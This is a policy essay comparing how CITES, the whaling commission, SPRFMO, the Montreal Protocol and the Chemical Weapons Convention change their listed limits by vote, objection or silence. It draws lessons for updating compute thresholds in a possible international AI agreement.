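A proposal is supposed to meet criteria that the parties have adopted by resolution. To qualify for Appendix I, a species must be affected by trade and have a small population, a restricted range or a marked decline in numbers. A species qualifies for Appendix II if it would eventually meet the Appendix I criteria without trade controls, or if harvesting for trade might reduce it so far that other threats could endanger it. The parties can also list a species because it looks like one already listed, to prevent smugglers from passing one off as the other.

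The *CITES Amendment Proposal Checklist* advises governments to test a species against these criteria before drafting a proposal, and then to collect published and unpublished evidence. A government that wants the Secretariat to consult the range states (the countries where the species lives) must submit its draft 330 days before the conference. By this route, even a proposal that meets every deadline takes about 14 months to become binding.

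Several bodies assess the proposals before the vote. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, analyses them jointly with TRAFFIC, a group that monitors the wildlife trade. For commercially fished species, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) convenes an expert panel. The Secretariat makes its own recommendation. The parties may ignore this advice, and when the advisers disagree, each side can cite the one that supports its position.

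*Think Before You Act*, an article on listing decisions, makes the common criticism that the criteria leave no room to consider what a listing will do. A trade ban can backfire, for example by taking away landowners' reasons for keeping a species on their land. A government voting on an AI threshold would presumably want to discuss the effects of the new number as well as the evidence that the old one was out of date, and rules that confine the debate to technical criteria could make that harder.

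### Samarkand, 2025

The parties submitted 51 proposals to the Samarkand conference. They adopted 39 and rejected 11, and one was withdrawn. They added 77 species to the appendices. Proposals to tighten controls passed far more often than proposals to loosen them. By my count from the Bulletin's record, 31 of the 34 proposals to add or tighten controls passed, some in a weaker form, compared with only five of the 13 to remove or relax them.

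Namibia's proposal to sell its registered ivory stocks lost by 81 votes to 22. Kazakhstan had more success with the saiga, an antelope whose numbers there had grown from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly 4 million, but only after negotiating extra safeguards with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Some governments complained that the parties were punishing successful conservation. The voting rule partly supports that complaint, because removing a restriction from the appendices takes the same two-thirds majority as adding one. An AI threshold may have to be raised as often as it is lowered, and requiring a high majority could then keep a burden on models that no longer worry anyone.

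The two-thirds rule also encouraged compromise. Tajikistan's proposal to put the striped hyena in Appendix I failed in committee by 75 votes to 47. When Tajikistan asked for Appendix II instead, the full conference agreed by consensus. A proposal to list guggul, a shrub whose resin goes into incense and traditional medicine, also failed in committee. It passed after Pakistan offered to exempt finished retail products, with 79 votes for, the minimum needed, and 39 against.

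The parties rejected the eel proposal by a wide margin. They had voted to list the European eel in Appendix II in 2007, but other eels, including the Japanese and American species, remained outside it. According to FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025), the European Union and Panama proposed to list the whole genus. The European Union argued mainly that young eels of different species are very hard to tell apart, so traffickers can sell the protected species as another. It offered to delay the listing by 18 months.

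Japan, a major consumer of eels, had already submitted more than 100 pages against the proposal, calling it unscientific and "excessive", according to The Jakarta Post's *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections* (2025). Other opponents said that some unlisted populations were healthy, that rapid DNA tests could now identify the species, and that the listing would harm livelihoods. Several African countries worried about the paperwork. The scientific advice was divided. The FAO panel advised against the listing, while the Secretariat recommended it and the IUCN–TRAFFIC analysis supported it. The Sustainable Eel Group's *Accelerating the Eel's recovery*, written from the losing side, complains that delegates quoted the FAO and ignored the other advice.

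Japan asked for a secret ballot, and the committee rejected the listing proposal by 100 votes to 35, with eight abstentions. Supporters needed 90 votes, two-thirds of the 135 cast for or against. The full conference confirmed the result. It also adopted a resolution urging countries with illegal eel fishing or trade to strengthen their controls, but resolutions are not binding. If the listing had passed, Japan could still have made a reservation, much as members of the whaling commission can object to a catch limit.

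### How long species wait

In a 2019 study in *Science*, Eyal Frank and David Wilcove examined how quickly the parties act on scientific warnings. For 958 species that the Red List identified as threatened by international trade, they compared the date of that warning with the date, if any, on which CITES first covered the species.

They found that 28 per cent of the species had no CITES protection. In 62 per cent of cases, the Red List identified the threat before CITES protected the species. Some of these species then went unlisted for up to 19 years, and others were still unlisted after up to 24. The most threatened species did no better than the rest. In another 36 per cent of cases, CITES protection came before the Red List identified the threat. The European eel seems to be a similar case, since IUCN classed it as critically endangered only in 2008, a year after the vote to list it.

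Some summaries overstate this delay. UChicago News' *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process* introduces the study by stating that two-thirds of species "wait decades", and EPIC, the university's energy policy institute, makes a similar claim. But the longest waits in the data are 19 and 24 years. If the groups do not overlap, about 34 per cent of the species waited and were then listed, some presumably after only a few years.

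Later work also found that many species were missing from CITES, but it did not measure how long they had waited to be listed. Challender and colleagues started from 38,245 threatened and near-threatened species on the Red List and judged that international trade was likely to threaten 2,211 of them. CITES covered 1,307 of these, or 59 per cent, and left out 904. Challender and colleagues thought the treaty did "moderately well". The share left out is larger than in the 2019 study, but this does not show that the backlog grew, because the two teams selected their species differently.

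A more basic objection is that the two lists have different purposes. *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* argues that CITES is chiefly a trade agreement, so nobody should expect its appendices to resemble a list of extinction risks. This is a good reason not to count every gap as a failure. The objection is weaker against these two studies than against a simple comparison of the lists, because both studies looked only at species for which the Red List gave some evidence of a threat from trade. Even so, such a species may not meet the CITES criteria or may not benefit from being listed.

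### Procedure or politics?

The formal steps account for little of a 19-year wait. Even a government that just misses a deadline can have a new listing in force within about four years if the parties accept its proposal. Over 19 years, a government could have proposed the species at any of about six conferences.

Threatened species usually seem to go unlisted because no party proposes them. Only parties can submit proposals, and they have no duty to work through the Red List. Challender and colleagues describe the process as "far from systematic". Range states put forward species that matter to them, and campaign groups draft proposals and look for a government willing to sponsor them. A threatened carp or timber tree may have no sponsor. The Samarkand results are consistent with this, since only three of the 34 proposals for stricter controls failed.

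That success rate may make the two-thirds requirement look like less of an obstacle than it is. Governments are less likely to prepare a proposal they expect to lose, so the requirement may be why some species are never proposed. A well-prepared proposal can also fail at the vote, as happened with the eels. Neither study separates species that nobody proposed from species that the parties turned down, so we don't know how much of the delay each accounts for. My guess is that most of it comes from the lack of a proposal.

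Frank and Wilcove recommended that CITES members vote promptly on Red List species threatened by trade. This would require no change to the treaty, because any party can already propose any species. Challender and colleagues developed a screening method that computers can run, and a paper to the CITES Standing Committee presented it as a way to find candidates. But people still have to write and assess the proposals, and the chair of the treaty's Animals Committee told the Samarkand conference that the workload had reached a "breaking point". At 77 species per conference, listing the 904 missing species would take about 12 conferences, or 35 years. The parties could go faster by listing whole groups at once, as they have done with some 28,000 orchids.

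The three-year gap between conferences matters more when the facts change quickly. Frank points out that some species have gone from common to nearly extinct in just a few years, which is about that long. A compute threshold can go out of date equally fast, so voting every three years would be too slow even if some government had a proposal ready each time.

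## Whaling and fishing limits: the right to object

The International Whaling Commission can change its rules in a few months, but any government can refuse a change simply by objecting. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) puts the hunting rules in an annex called the Schedule, which can limit how many whales may be killed in a season. A newer South Pacific fisheries treaty keeps the right to object but makes a state justify its objection before a panel.

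### How a whaling rule changes

Article V of the whaling convention lists what the Schedule may regulate, including protected species, seasons, closed waters, hunting gear and the total catch. Amendments to the Schedule must be based on scientific findings and take account of the whaling industry and its customers. They may not divide a catch limit among factory ships, which process whales at sea.

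Each member government has one vote, and an amendment needs three-quarters of the votes cast. The commission then notifies every government, and if none objects within 90 days, the amendment binds them all. A single objection postpones it for everyone by another 90 days, during which other governments may object too. If an objection arrives late in that second period, the others have 30 days from its receipt to object. The amendment then binds every government that has not objected. The process takes at most 210 days from notification.

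The extension lets a government reconsider once it knows a competitor will not be bound. That seems fair, but it also gives other governments time to object too.

In practice the commission has allowed slightly more than 90 days. One set of amendments, sent out on 25 June 1949, came into force 108 days later, on 11 October, according to a certificate by the commission's secretary, Dobson. In 1951 Australia objected to a rule on sperm whales. The other amendments took effect on 18 November, but the sperm whale rule did not take effect until 20 February 1952, according to a commission circular, *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*. An objection therefore delays only the provision it concerns. The procedure is still about as quick. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) includes amendments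 adopted in September 2018 that took effect on 29 December.

### The 1982 vote and the states that objected

In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero for all whale stocks from the 1985/86 season. Abstentions do not count, so supporters needed 24 of the 32 votes. Many non-whaling states had joined in the preceding years, and few of the governments that voted in favour still had a whaling industry.

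The amendment required the commission to review the zero limits by 1990 but set no expiry date. The limits remain until three-quarters of the votes favour a change, so a little over a quarter of the votes can preserve them indefinitely.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. The Soviet Union kept its objection, which Russia still maintains, but stopped commercial whaling in 1987.

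Japan gave up its objection because it wanted to keep fishing in American waters. Under an American law of 1979, a country lost at least half its fishing quota in those waters if the Secretary of Commerce certified that its nationals were diminishing the effectiveness of the whaling convention. The Secretary could certify a country even if it had lawfully objected. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and that the United States would not certify it. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the Secretary had to certify Japan, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1986, five to four.

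Japan's whalers then continued under Article VIII of the convention, which lets any government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government decides how many, and the catch is exempt from the Schedule. Article VIII also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research, but Japan started a new one the following year. Meanwhile, the American threat had become ineffective because the United States had largely closed its waters to foreign fishing fleets.

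Norway kept its objection, so the zero limit does not bind it. It paused commercial whaling in the late 1980s and resumed in 1993. Its government has lately set quotas of roughly 1,000 minke whales a year or more, though whalers usually catch about half that or less.

Iceland had voted against the zero limits but did not object in time, and Article V does not allow late objections. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the zero limits. The commission accepted the reservation by a single vote, which gave Iceland the opt-out it could have had by objecting in time. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

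Japan left the commission instead. In September 2018 the commission had rejected, by 41 votes to 27, Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Under Article XI, a government can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. After Japan gave notice, other governments had a month to give notice that they would leave too, but none did.

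### Objections that a panel reviews

Under Article V, a government can object without giving reasons or offering anything in return, and its objection can last forever. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose convention took effect in 2012, has a stricter rule. Its commission tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, can adopt catch limits by three-quarters of the votes cast. A decision becomes binding 90 days after notification, and a member has 60 days to object.

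The convention allows only two grounds for an objection: that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against the member, or that it is inconsistent with the convention or certain other rules of the law of the sea. The objecting member must explain its grounds in detail and adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect" and starts on the same date. A review panel must then be set up within 30 days of the objection deadline. The objecting state and the commission's chairperson each choose one panelist and jointly choose a third, who chairs the panel. The panel has 45 days to report, so the process should take at most 135 days from notification.

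*Article 17*, SPRFMO's own list of objections, records three, all about jack mackerel. The stock was already severely depleted when the organisation began work. Its total biomass had fallen by an estimated 65 per cent between 2006 and 2010, to 11 per cent of the level expected without fishing. Governments had first tried voluntary limits, but four delegations refused to join an agreed cut of 2011 catches to 60 per cent of the previous year's, and China offered a smaller cut.

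| | Russia, 2013 | Ecuador, 2018 | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's allocation (tonnes) | None | 1,377 | About 32,650 |
| Allocation the state wanted (tonnes) | 19,944 | 6,500 | About 35,450 |
| Did the panel find discrimination? | Yes | No | Yes, in the procedure |
| Days from objection to findings | 77 | 69 | 82 |
| Days from the panel's creation to findings | 45 | 41 | 45 |

The 2013 case, the first of its kind (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings*, 2013), arose from the catch Russia had reported for one ship, the *Lafayette*. The commission had set a total limit of 360,000 tonnes and divided it in proportion to each member's catch in 2010. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year, all from the *Lafayette*. French inspectors who boarded the ship had found no fishing gear, and Peruvian records showed that Peru's boats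 had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to it. The commission disregarded the Russian figure, so Russia received no allocation.

The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) accepted that the commission had acted urgently and had not planned this result. But it found no convincing reason to give nothing to a country with a long history in the fishery while others, possibly including recent arrivals, gained from its exclusion, and it judged this to be unjustifiable discrimination. The panel still rejected Russia's alternative, a limit of 19,944 tonnes. Russia had promised to stop fishing once the total catch reached 360,000 tonnes, but until then its boats could take fish that other members had been counting on.

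The panel recommended that Russia fish only once the year's total catch looked likely to fall short of the limit, and stop when the total reached it. Russia had won the argument about discrimination, but the recommendation gave it only the unused part of the limit. Reported catches for 2013 came to 353,123 tonnes, which left less than 7,000 tonnes unused. By 2018, the commission was allocating Russia 18,907 tonnes.

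Ecuador complained that its allocation was too small to use. It wanted 6,500 tonnes, which it said was the least that would make a single vessel profitable, and argued that the commission had favoured countries with a history of large catches. Because of an earthquake, Ecuador had missed the 2017 meeting, which set members' percentage shares for several years. When the commission applied those percentages in 2018, Ecuador cast the only vote against.

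The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) rejected both grounds. The commission had wide discretion over allocations, and had given Ecuador its first one in 2015 even though it had no previous catch on the high seas. The panel warned that refusing Ecuador an increase for much longer might become discriminatory, but thought it was too early to say so. It also rejected Ecuador's alternative. Ecuador wanted to draw on a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes, which was really an allowance for fishing in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters. Moving part of it to the high seas would have raised the binding limit there without guaranteeing lower catches elsewhere. (Ecuador had transferred its whole 2018 allocation to Chile less than four weeks before objecting, but the panel held that this did not invalidate the objection.)

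The 2023 case is perhaps the most relevant to AI. The commission raised the total limit by 20 per cent but cut most members' percentage shares to make room for Chile and three newcomers. It adopted the measure by 13 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Peru against. Those three were among only six members that had been catching significant amounts of jack mackerel themselves. The ten members that caught little or none all voted in favour. Russia and China objected, though China later withdrew its objection.

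According to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), the commission was entitled to reduce a member's share without that member's consent. But the commission had spent only five days negotiating shares meant to last ten years, and had paid too little attention to the concerns of Russia and members in a similar position. The panel called this procedural discrimination. It cut Russia's proposed limit to 33,974 tonnes, about 1,300 more than the commission had allowed, and confirmed that the total limit still bound Russia.

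An AI agreement could easily produce a similar vote, in which most members train no large models and outvote the few that do. Those few would have a reasonable claim to be heard properly before the threshold changed, but not to a veto.

### Do opt-outs empty the cap?

Defenders of opt-outs say that a state with an exemption is better than a state outside the treaty. Their best example is Norway, which still belongs to the whaling commission, reports its catches and takes part in the scientific work. Japan gave up its objection and eventually left, but only after three decades, and for most of that time it could still hunt under research permits.

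The right to object may also have made the zero limit possible. Whaling states accepted a treaty that let a three-quarters majority change the rules, partly because they could opt out of any change. Without that right, they might have insisted on consensus, and the 1982 proposal would then have failed.

But Japan's departure did not lead to more whaling. Japan ended its Antarctic hunt and has since killed fewer whales each year than its research programmes did just before it left. The commission mainly lost authority over a whaling country, and it already had little authority over Norway.

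Critics of opt-outs say the 1982 limit bound mostly states that had no wish to hunt whales, and legally they are nearly right. A whaling state also gains more from an objection than a trading state usually gains from a CITES reservation, because it can hunt whales and sell the meat at home without any other country's cooperation. Yet the commercial catch fell from more than 10,000 whales a year at the start of the 1980s to around 1,000 or fewer in most recent years. American pressure and falling demand for whale meat explain much of the decline, but the limit also mattered, because the American law applied only to countries that undermined an international rule.

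SPRFMO's design is less open to this criticism, because an objection cannot simply remove the cap. From 2013 to 2017, reported catches in the area under the binding limit exceeded it only in 2014, by about 1 per cent. By 2018 the stock had nearly recovered, and the SPRFMO Review Panel credited members' willingness to restrain their catches. Three objections are too few to prove that the review procedure was responsible for the recovery, but they did not stop it.

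A larger gap was in coastal states' own waters, where the binding limit applies only if the state consents. Peru has not consented. In 2023, some members complained that Peru's catches had pushed the total above the recommended level for the fourth year running. Peru did not need to object, because the binding limit had never applied in its waters. An AI agreement that exempted military or government projects from its threshold could have the same weakness, however strict its rules on objections.

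Objections to AI thresholds would also be harder for a panel to review. A fisheries panel can compare tonnages and check whether an alternative would push the total catch over the limit. If a state objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and proposed a capability test instead, a panel would have to decide whether the test covered roughly the same models. It might need confidential training records, and 45 days could be too short.

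SPRFMO does not allow objections to emergency measures, which its commission can adopt when fishing seriously threatens a stock. These measures are temporary, and the commission must reconsider them at its next meeting. States might accept a sudden cut in a compute threshold on the same terms, knowing it would lapse unless they voted to keep it.

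## The Montreal Protocol: limits tightened by binding vote

A party that votes against a lower limit under the Montreal Protocol still has to comply with it. It cannot opt out, as a whaling country can, or gather objections to block the change, as a MARPOL party can. The protocol dates from 1987 and took effect on 1 January 1989. Its parties are 197 states and the European Union. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

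### Article 2(9) step by step

Under the protocol, an adjustment is a change to existing limits that binds all parties once they adopt it. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties adjust how much of a controlled substance they may produce or consume, and by when. They can also adjust the substance's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage a given quantity does. They must base these changes on expert assessments, which they must arrange at least every four years.

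The protocol's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort". The proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The United Nations notifies all parties of the decision, which normally takes effect six months later.

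An adjustment therefore takes at least a year from circulation, plus the time the United Nations needs to send the notice. The notice took about two months for the adjustments the parties adopted on 7 December 1995, and the UN's *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date they would take effect.

Under the original 1987 text (reprinted in HMSO, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This favoured the largest consumers, much as MARPOL's tonnage test favours states with large fleets. The London Amendment (reproduced in UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990) replaced the consumption test with the double majority.

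Suppose 150 parties vote, of which 110 are developing countries, roughly the protocol's real proportions. An adjustment needs 100 votes. The developing countries could supply all of them, but 21 of the other 40 parties must also agree, so any 20 of those 40 can block it. The requirement for a majority of developing countries makes no difference in this example, because any proposal with 100 votes includes at least 60 of theirs. It would matter only if they made up a smaller share of the voters, as they probably did in 1990.

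An AI agreement could also require a majority in each of two groups, with states that have large AI developers in one and states that don't in the other. A similar rule that grouped members by catch would have defeated the jack mackerel measure put to a vote in the South Pacific in 2023, because only three of the six members with significant catches supported it.

### New substances need an amendment

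The parties can adjust limits only on substances that the protocol already controls. To add a substance, they must use Article 2(10), which requires an amendment that each state then ratifies. The 1987 text was less clear because it also provided that a decision to add a substance would take effect with a two-thirds vote. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

Four meetings adopted both adjustments and an amendment, which makes the two procedures easy to compare. The table shows the first three.

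| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | 1994 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |

The London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), and the London amendment took effect on 10 August 1992 (HMSO, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). That was a little over eight months after adoption for the adjustments and more than 25 months for the amendment.

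The amendment then bound only the states that had ratified it. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, it took until 2014, 24 years after the London meeting, for every party to ratify the first four amendments. The fifth, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect ozone but warm the climate. The parties first considered adding HFCs in 2009, and the amendment took effect in January 2019. InforMEA's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* lists 174 parties to it, so about two dozen members of the protocol have not joined.

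Adjustments that are "binding on all parties" do not always bind every party to the Protocol. In 1992 the parties adjusted the limits on the original CFCs and halons, and those adjustments bound everyone. They also adjusted the limits on several chemicals that the London Amendment had added two years earlier, but those adjustments bound only the states that had ratified that amendment.

States have a strong reason to ratify amendments. Under Article 4, parties must ban trade in a controlled substance with any state that has not accepted the controls on it, unless a meeting of the parties finds that the state complies anyway. A state that does not ratify an amendment can therefore lose its suppliers and export markets for the chemicals it covers.

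Under an AI agreement that followed this model, the parties could lower a FLOP threshold by adjustment. They would probably need an amendment to add a capability threshold if the agreement had only a compute threshold.

### The falling cap on CFCs

The 1987 agreement first froze developed countries' consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, starting in mid-1989. The limit was then to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The last step would take effect automatically unless the parties cancelled it by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption.

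The parties replaced this schedule twice before any of its cuts took effect. The table shows the consumption each version allowed developed countries, as a percentage of the 1986 level. The second and third versions come from UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) and *Annex I* (1992).

| Year | Schedule of 1987 | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
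| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 1990 adjustment dropped the 80 per cent step, so it would have allowed more consumption in 1994 than the original schedule did, in exchange for much deeper cuts later. It also committed the parties to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up, and they did so in Copenhagen.

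The Copenhagen adjustment took effect on 22 September 1993, and its first new limit applied from 1 January 1994, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. That limit cut developed countries' permitted consumption from 100 per cent to 25 per cent. By then, companies had known about the cut for 13 months, but it had been legally binding for only three.

The 1987 text let developing countries with low consumption delay each step by ten years, and they had to end their use of CFCs by 2010.

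A compute threshold could also follow a fixed schedule, with a vote needed only to change it. The CFC schedule was easier to design, though, because the parties knew they wanted to reach zero and argued mainly about how fast. A compute threshold has no obvious end point and may sometimes need to rise.

### HCFCs and the 2007 adjustment

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage ozone less than CFCs do, and industry used them as substitutes. The parties began controlling HCFCs by amendment in 1992, and could then tighten the limits by adjustment. The 2007 adjustment, UNEP's *Annex III* (2007), changed the consumption limits as follows. The figures are percentages of each group's baseline.

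| From | Developed, before | Developed, after | Developing, before | Developing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 25 | No limit | No limit |
| 2013 | 35 | 25 | No limit | 100 |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 | No limit | 90 |
| 2016 | 10 | 10 | 2015 level | 90 |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2015 level | 65 |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2015 level | 32.5 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 2015 level | 2.5 |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

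The 0.5 and 2.5 per cent are allowances for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners, and the 2.5 per cent is an average over ten years. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* lists the earlier limits for developing countries.

The 2007 adjustment hardly changed developed countries' consumption limits but tightened their production limits. The pre-2007 text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), had frozen their HCFC production from 2004 without requiring further cuts. The adjustment lowered the production limit to 25 per cent in 2010, 10 per cent in 2015 and zero in 2020, apart from the servicing allowance and, in the earlier years, some production for developing countries.

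The change was much larger for developing countries. The old rule would have set their limit at their 2015 consumption, so a country could get a higher limit by using more HCFCs until then. The new baseline was their average consumption in 2009 and 2010, which left much less time to raise the limit this way.

Adjustments can also loosen a limit. In November 2018 the parties changed the HCFC rules to let themselves permit essential uses in developed countries after 2020, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* records. The change took effect seven months later, in June 2019.

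### Why governments accepted binding votes

Money was probably the main reason developing countries accepted binding votes on the limits. The London Amendment, which introduced the double majority, also created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of meeting the limits. The fund received US$507.5 million for 2015 to 2017. Gallagher argues that the London bargain set the pattern for later environmental negotiations between rich and poor countries.

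The parties linked this money to the limits. If a developing country has taken every practicable step and still cannot comply because the funding or technology transfer is inadequate, it can notify the secretariat. The other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the notice. When the parties tightened the HCFC limits in 2007, they agreed in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* that funding would be "stable and sufficient" to cover the agreed costs of the faster schedule.

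The expert panels made it harder to argue that a proposed limit was arbitrary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) describes how one panel compared four rival schedules for HFCs. For developing countries, the panel estimated that North America's proposal would avoid about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and cost the fund US$3.4–5.3 billion. India's slower proposal would avoid 26 billion tonnes and cost US$9.3–14.2 billion. Saudi Arabia and several other countries wanted the panel to explain its calculations and include more costs. The panel acknowledged gaps in its data but noted that the parties had made important decisions with incomplete information before and could correct them at later reviews.

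An AI agreement would need assessment panels like the Montreal Protocol's. A four-year assessment cycle suits an industry that replaces refrigerants over a decade, but it would be too slow for a compute threshold.

A government could also accept a ban more easily if it knew that it could later ask for an exemption for, say, asthma inhalers. The parties could agree to permit essential uses after a ban took effect, and developed countries could produce limited extra amounts to meet developing countries' basic needs.

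### Has anyone forced a vote?

No adjustment seems ever to have gone to a contested vote. Grist's *UN Climate Talks Are Built on Consensus. That's Part of the Problem* reports that the protocol's parties did not vote on anything until 2016. That period includes every adjustment from 1990 to 2007. Grist does not identify the 2016 vote, but the parties adopted no adjustment that year. They did adopt the Kigali Amendment, after talks that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin said "went to the brink and back".

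The option of voting may still have mattered. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because of the threat of a vote. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to negotiate an exemption or a later date first. Countries at the UN climate talks can't threaten a vote, because oil-producing countries blocked the rule that would have allowed voting.

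It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed, since the ozone parties also had the fund, the exemptions and the trade bans. The long dispute over HFCs fits Blue Sky's explanation, because outvoting a country on an amendment achieves little if that country can then refuse to ratify it. But HFCs were a new subject for the treaty, and the parties might have taken years to agree on them under any voting rule.

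### *NRDC v. EPA*

An exemption for methyl bromide led to the main court case on what the parties' later decisions mean in national law. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. In 1997 the parties adjusted its limits to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005. The adjustment exempted whatever amount the parties "decide to permit" for critical uses.

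The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003 and agreed at an extra meeting the following March. They recognised American critical uses of 8,942 tonnes and allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption, with the rest to come from existing stocks. They also repeated earlier conditions that a government should allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs.

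The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA should have subtracted existing stocks, which seemed to be at least as large as the whole 2005 allocation, and reserved them for critical uses. It also argued that the EPA should have checked whether users could manage with less.

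The D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the American statute that implements the protocol, and that federal courts could not enforce them. It reasoned that nothing in the protocol suggested these decisions bound domestic courts. The protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" on exemptions, and the parties' conditions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting its words. The parties had also met again after the EPA issued its rule and had neither criticised the United States nor begun non-compliance proceedings, which the court took as a sign that they too saw the decisions as political commitments.

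The court also worried that if the decisions were law, Congress would have unconstitutionally given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. It compared the situation to a fuel-saving treaty whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which nobody would regard as American law. The court avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. A case note with the same title as the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), therefore treats the constitutional remarks as dicta, meaning comments the ruling did not depend on. Cotter (2008) argues that the ruling itself violates the separation of powers.

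NRDC had a reasonable argument from the text. The protocol bans methyl bromide except to the extent that the parties permit it, so an agency that ignores the parties' conditions is arguably exceeding the exception. But the EPA had kept to the agreed tonnages, so the case was only about the conditions attached to them.

Adjustments have a stronger position in American law than the critical-use decisions. They change the protocol's text under a procedure that makes them binding, and the Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The critical-use decisions did not go through that procedure, and both sides agreed that they were not adjustments. The court noted that adjustments need no ratification either, but it did not consider whether its constitutional concerns applied to them.

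Congress had been more cautious about methyl bromide. It told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. A later adjustment would still have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA might have needed a new statute to enforce it. A national law implementing an AI treaty could cause the same problem if it copied the threshold in force on a particular day instead of referring to the annex as amended.

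## The Chemical Weapons Convention: schedule changes by silence

A change to the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention binds every party, like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but the parties may never vote on it. A council of 41 governments recommends the change, and it is approved if no party objects within 90 days. If any party objects, a conference of all the parties can still adopt the change by a two-thirds majority. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers it.

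### Three lists and a general ban

The convention's Annex on Chemicals lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other poisons that states have developed as weapons, along with a few chemicals used in the last steps of making them. Under the rules reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may send them only to another party to the convention, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand.

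Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and the OPCW can inspect the larger ones.

The convention defines chemical weapons in Article II, not in its schedules. The definition covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The schedules state that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019). Chlorine is on none of them, but OPCW investigators reported that it was used as a chemical weapon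 in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, according to the CWC Coalition's daily conference reports, *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019).

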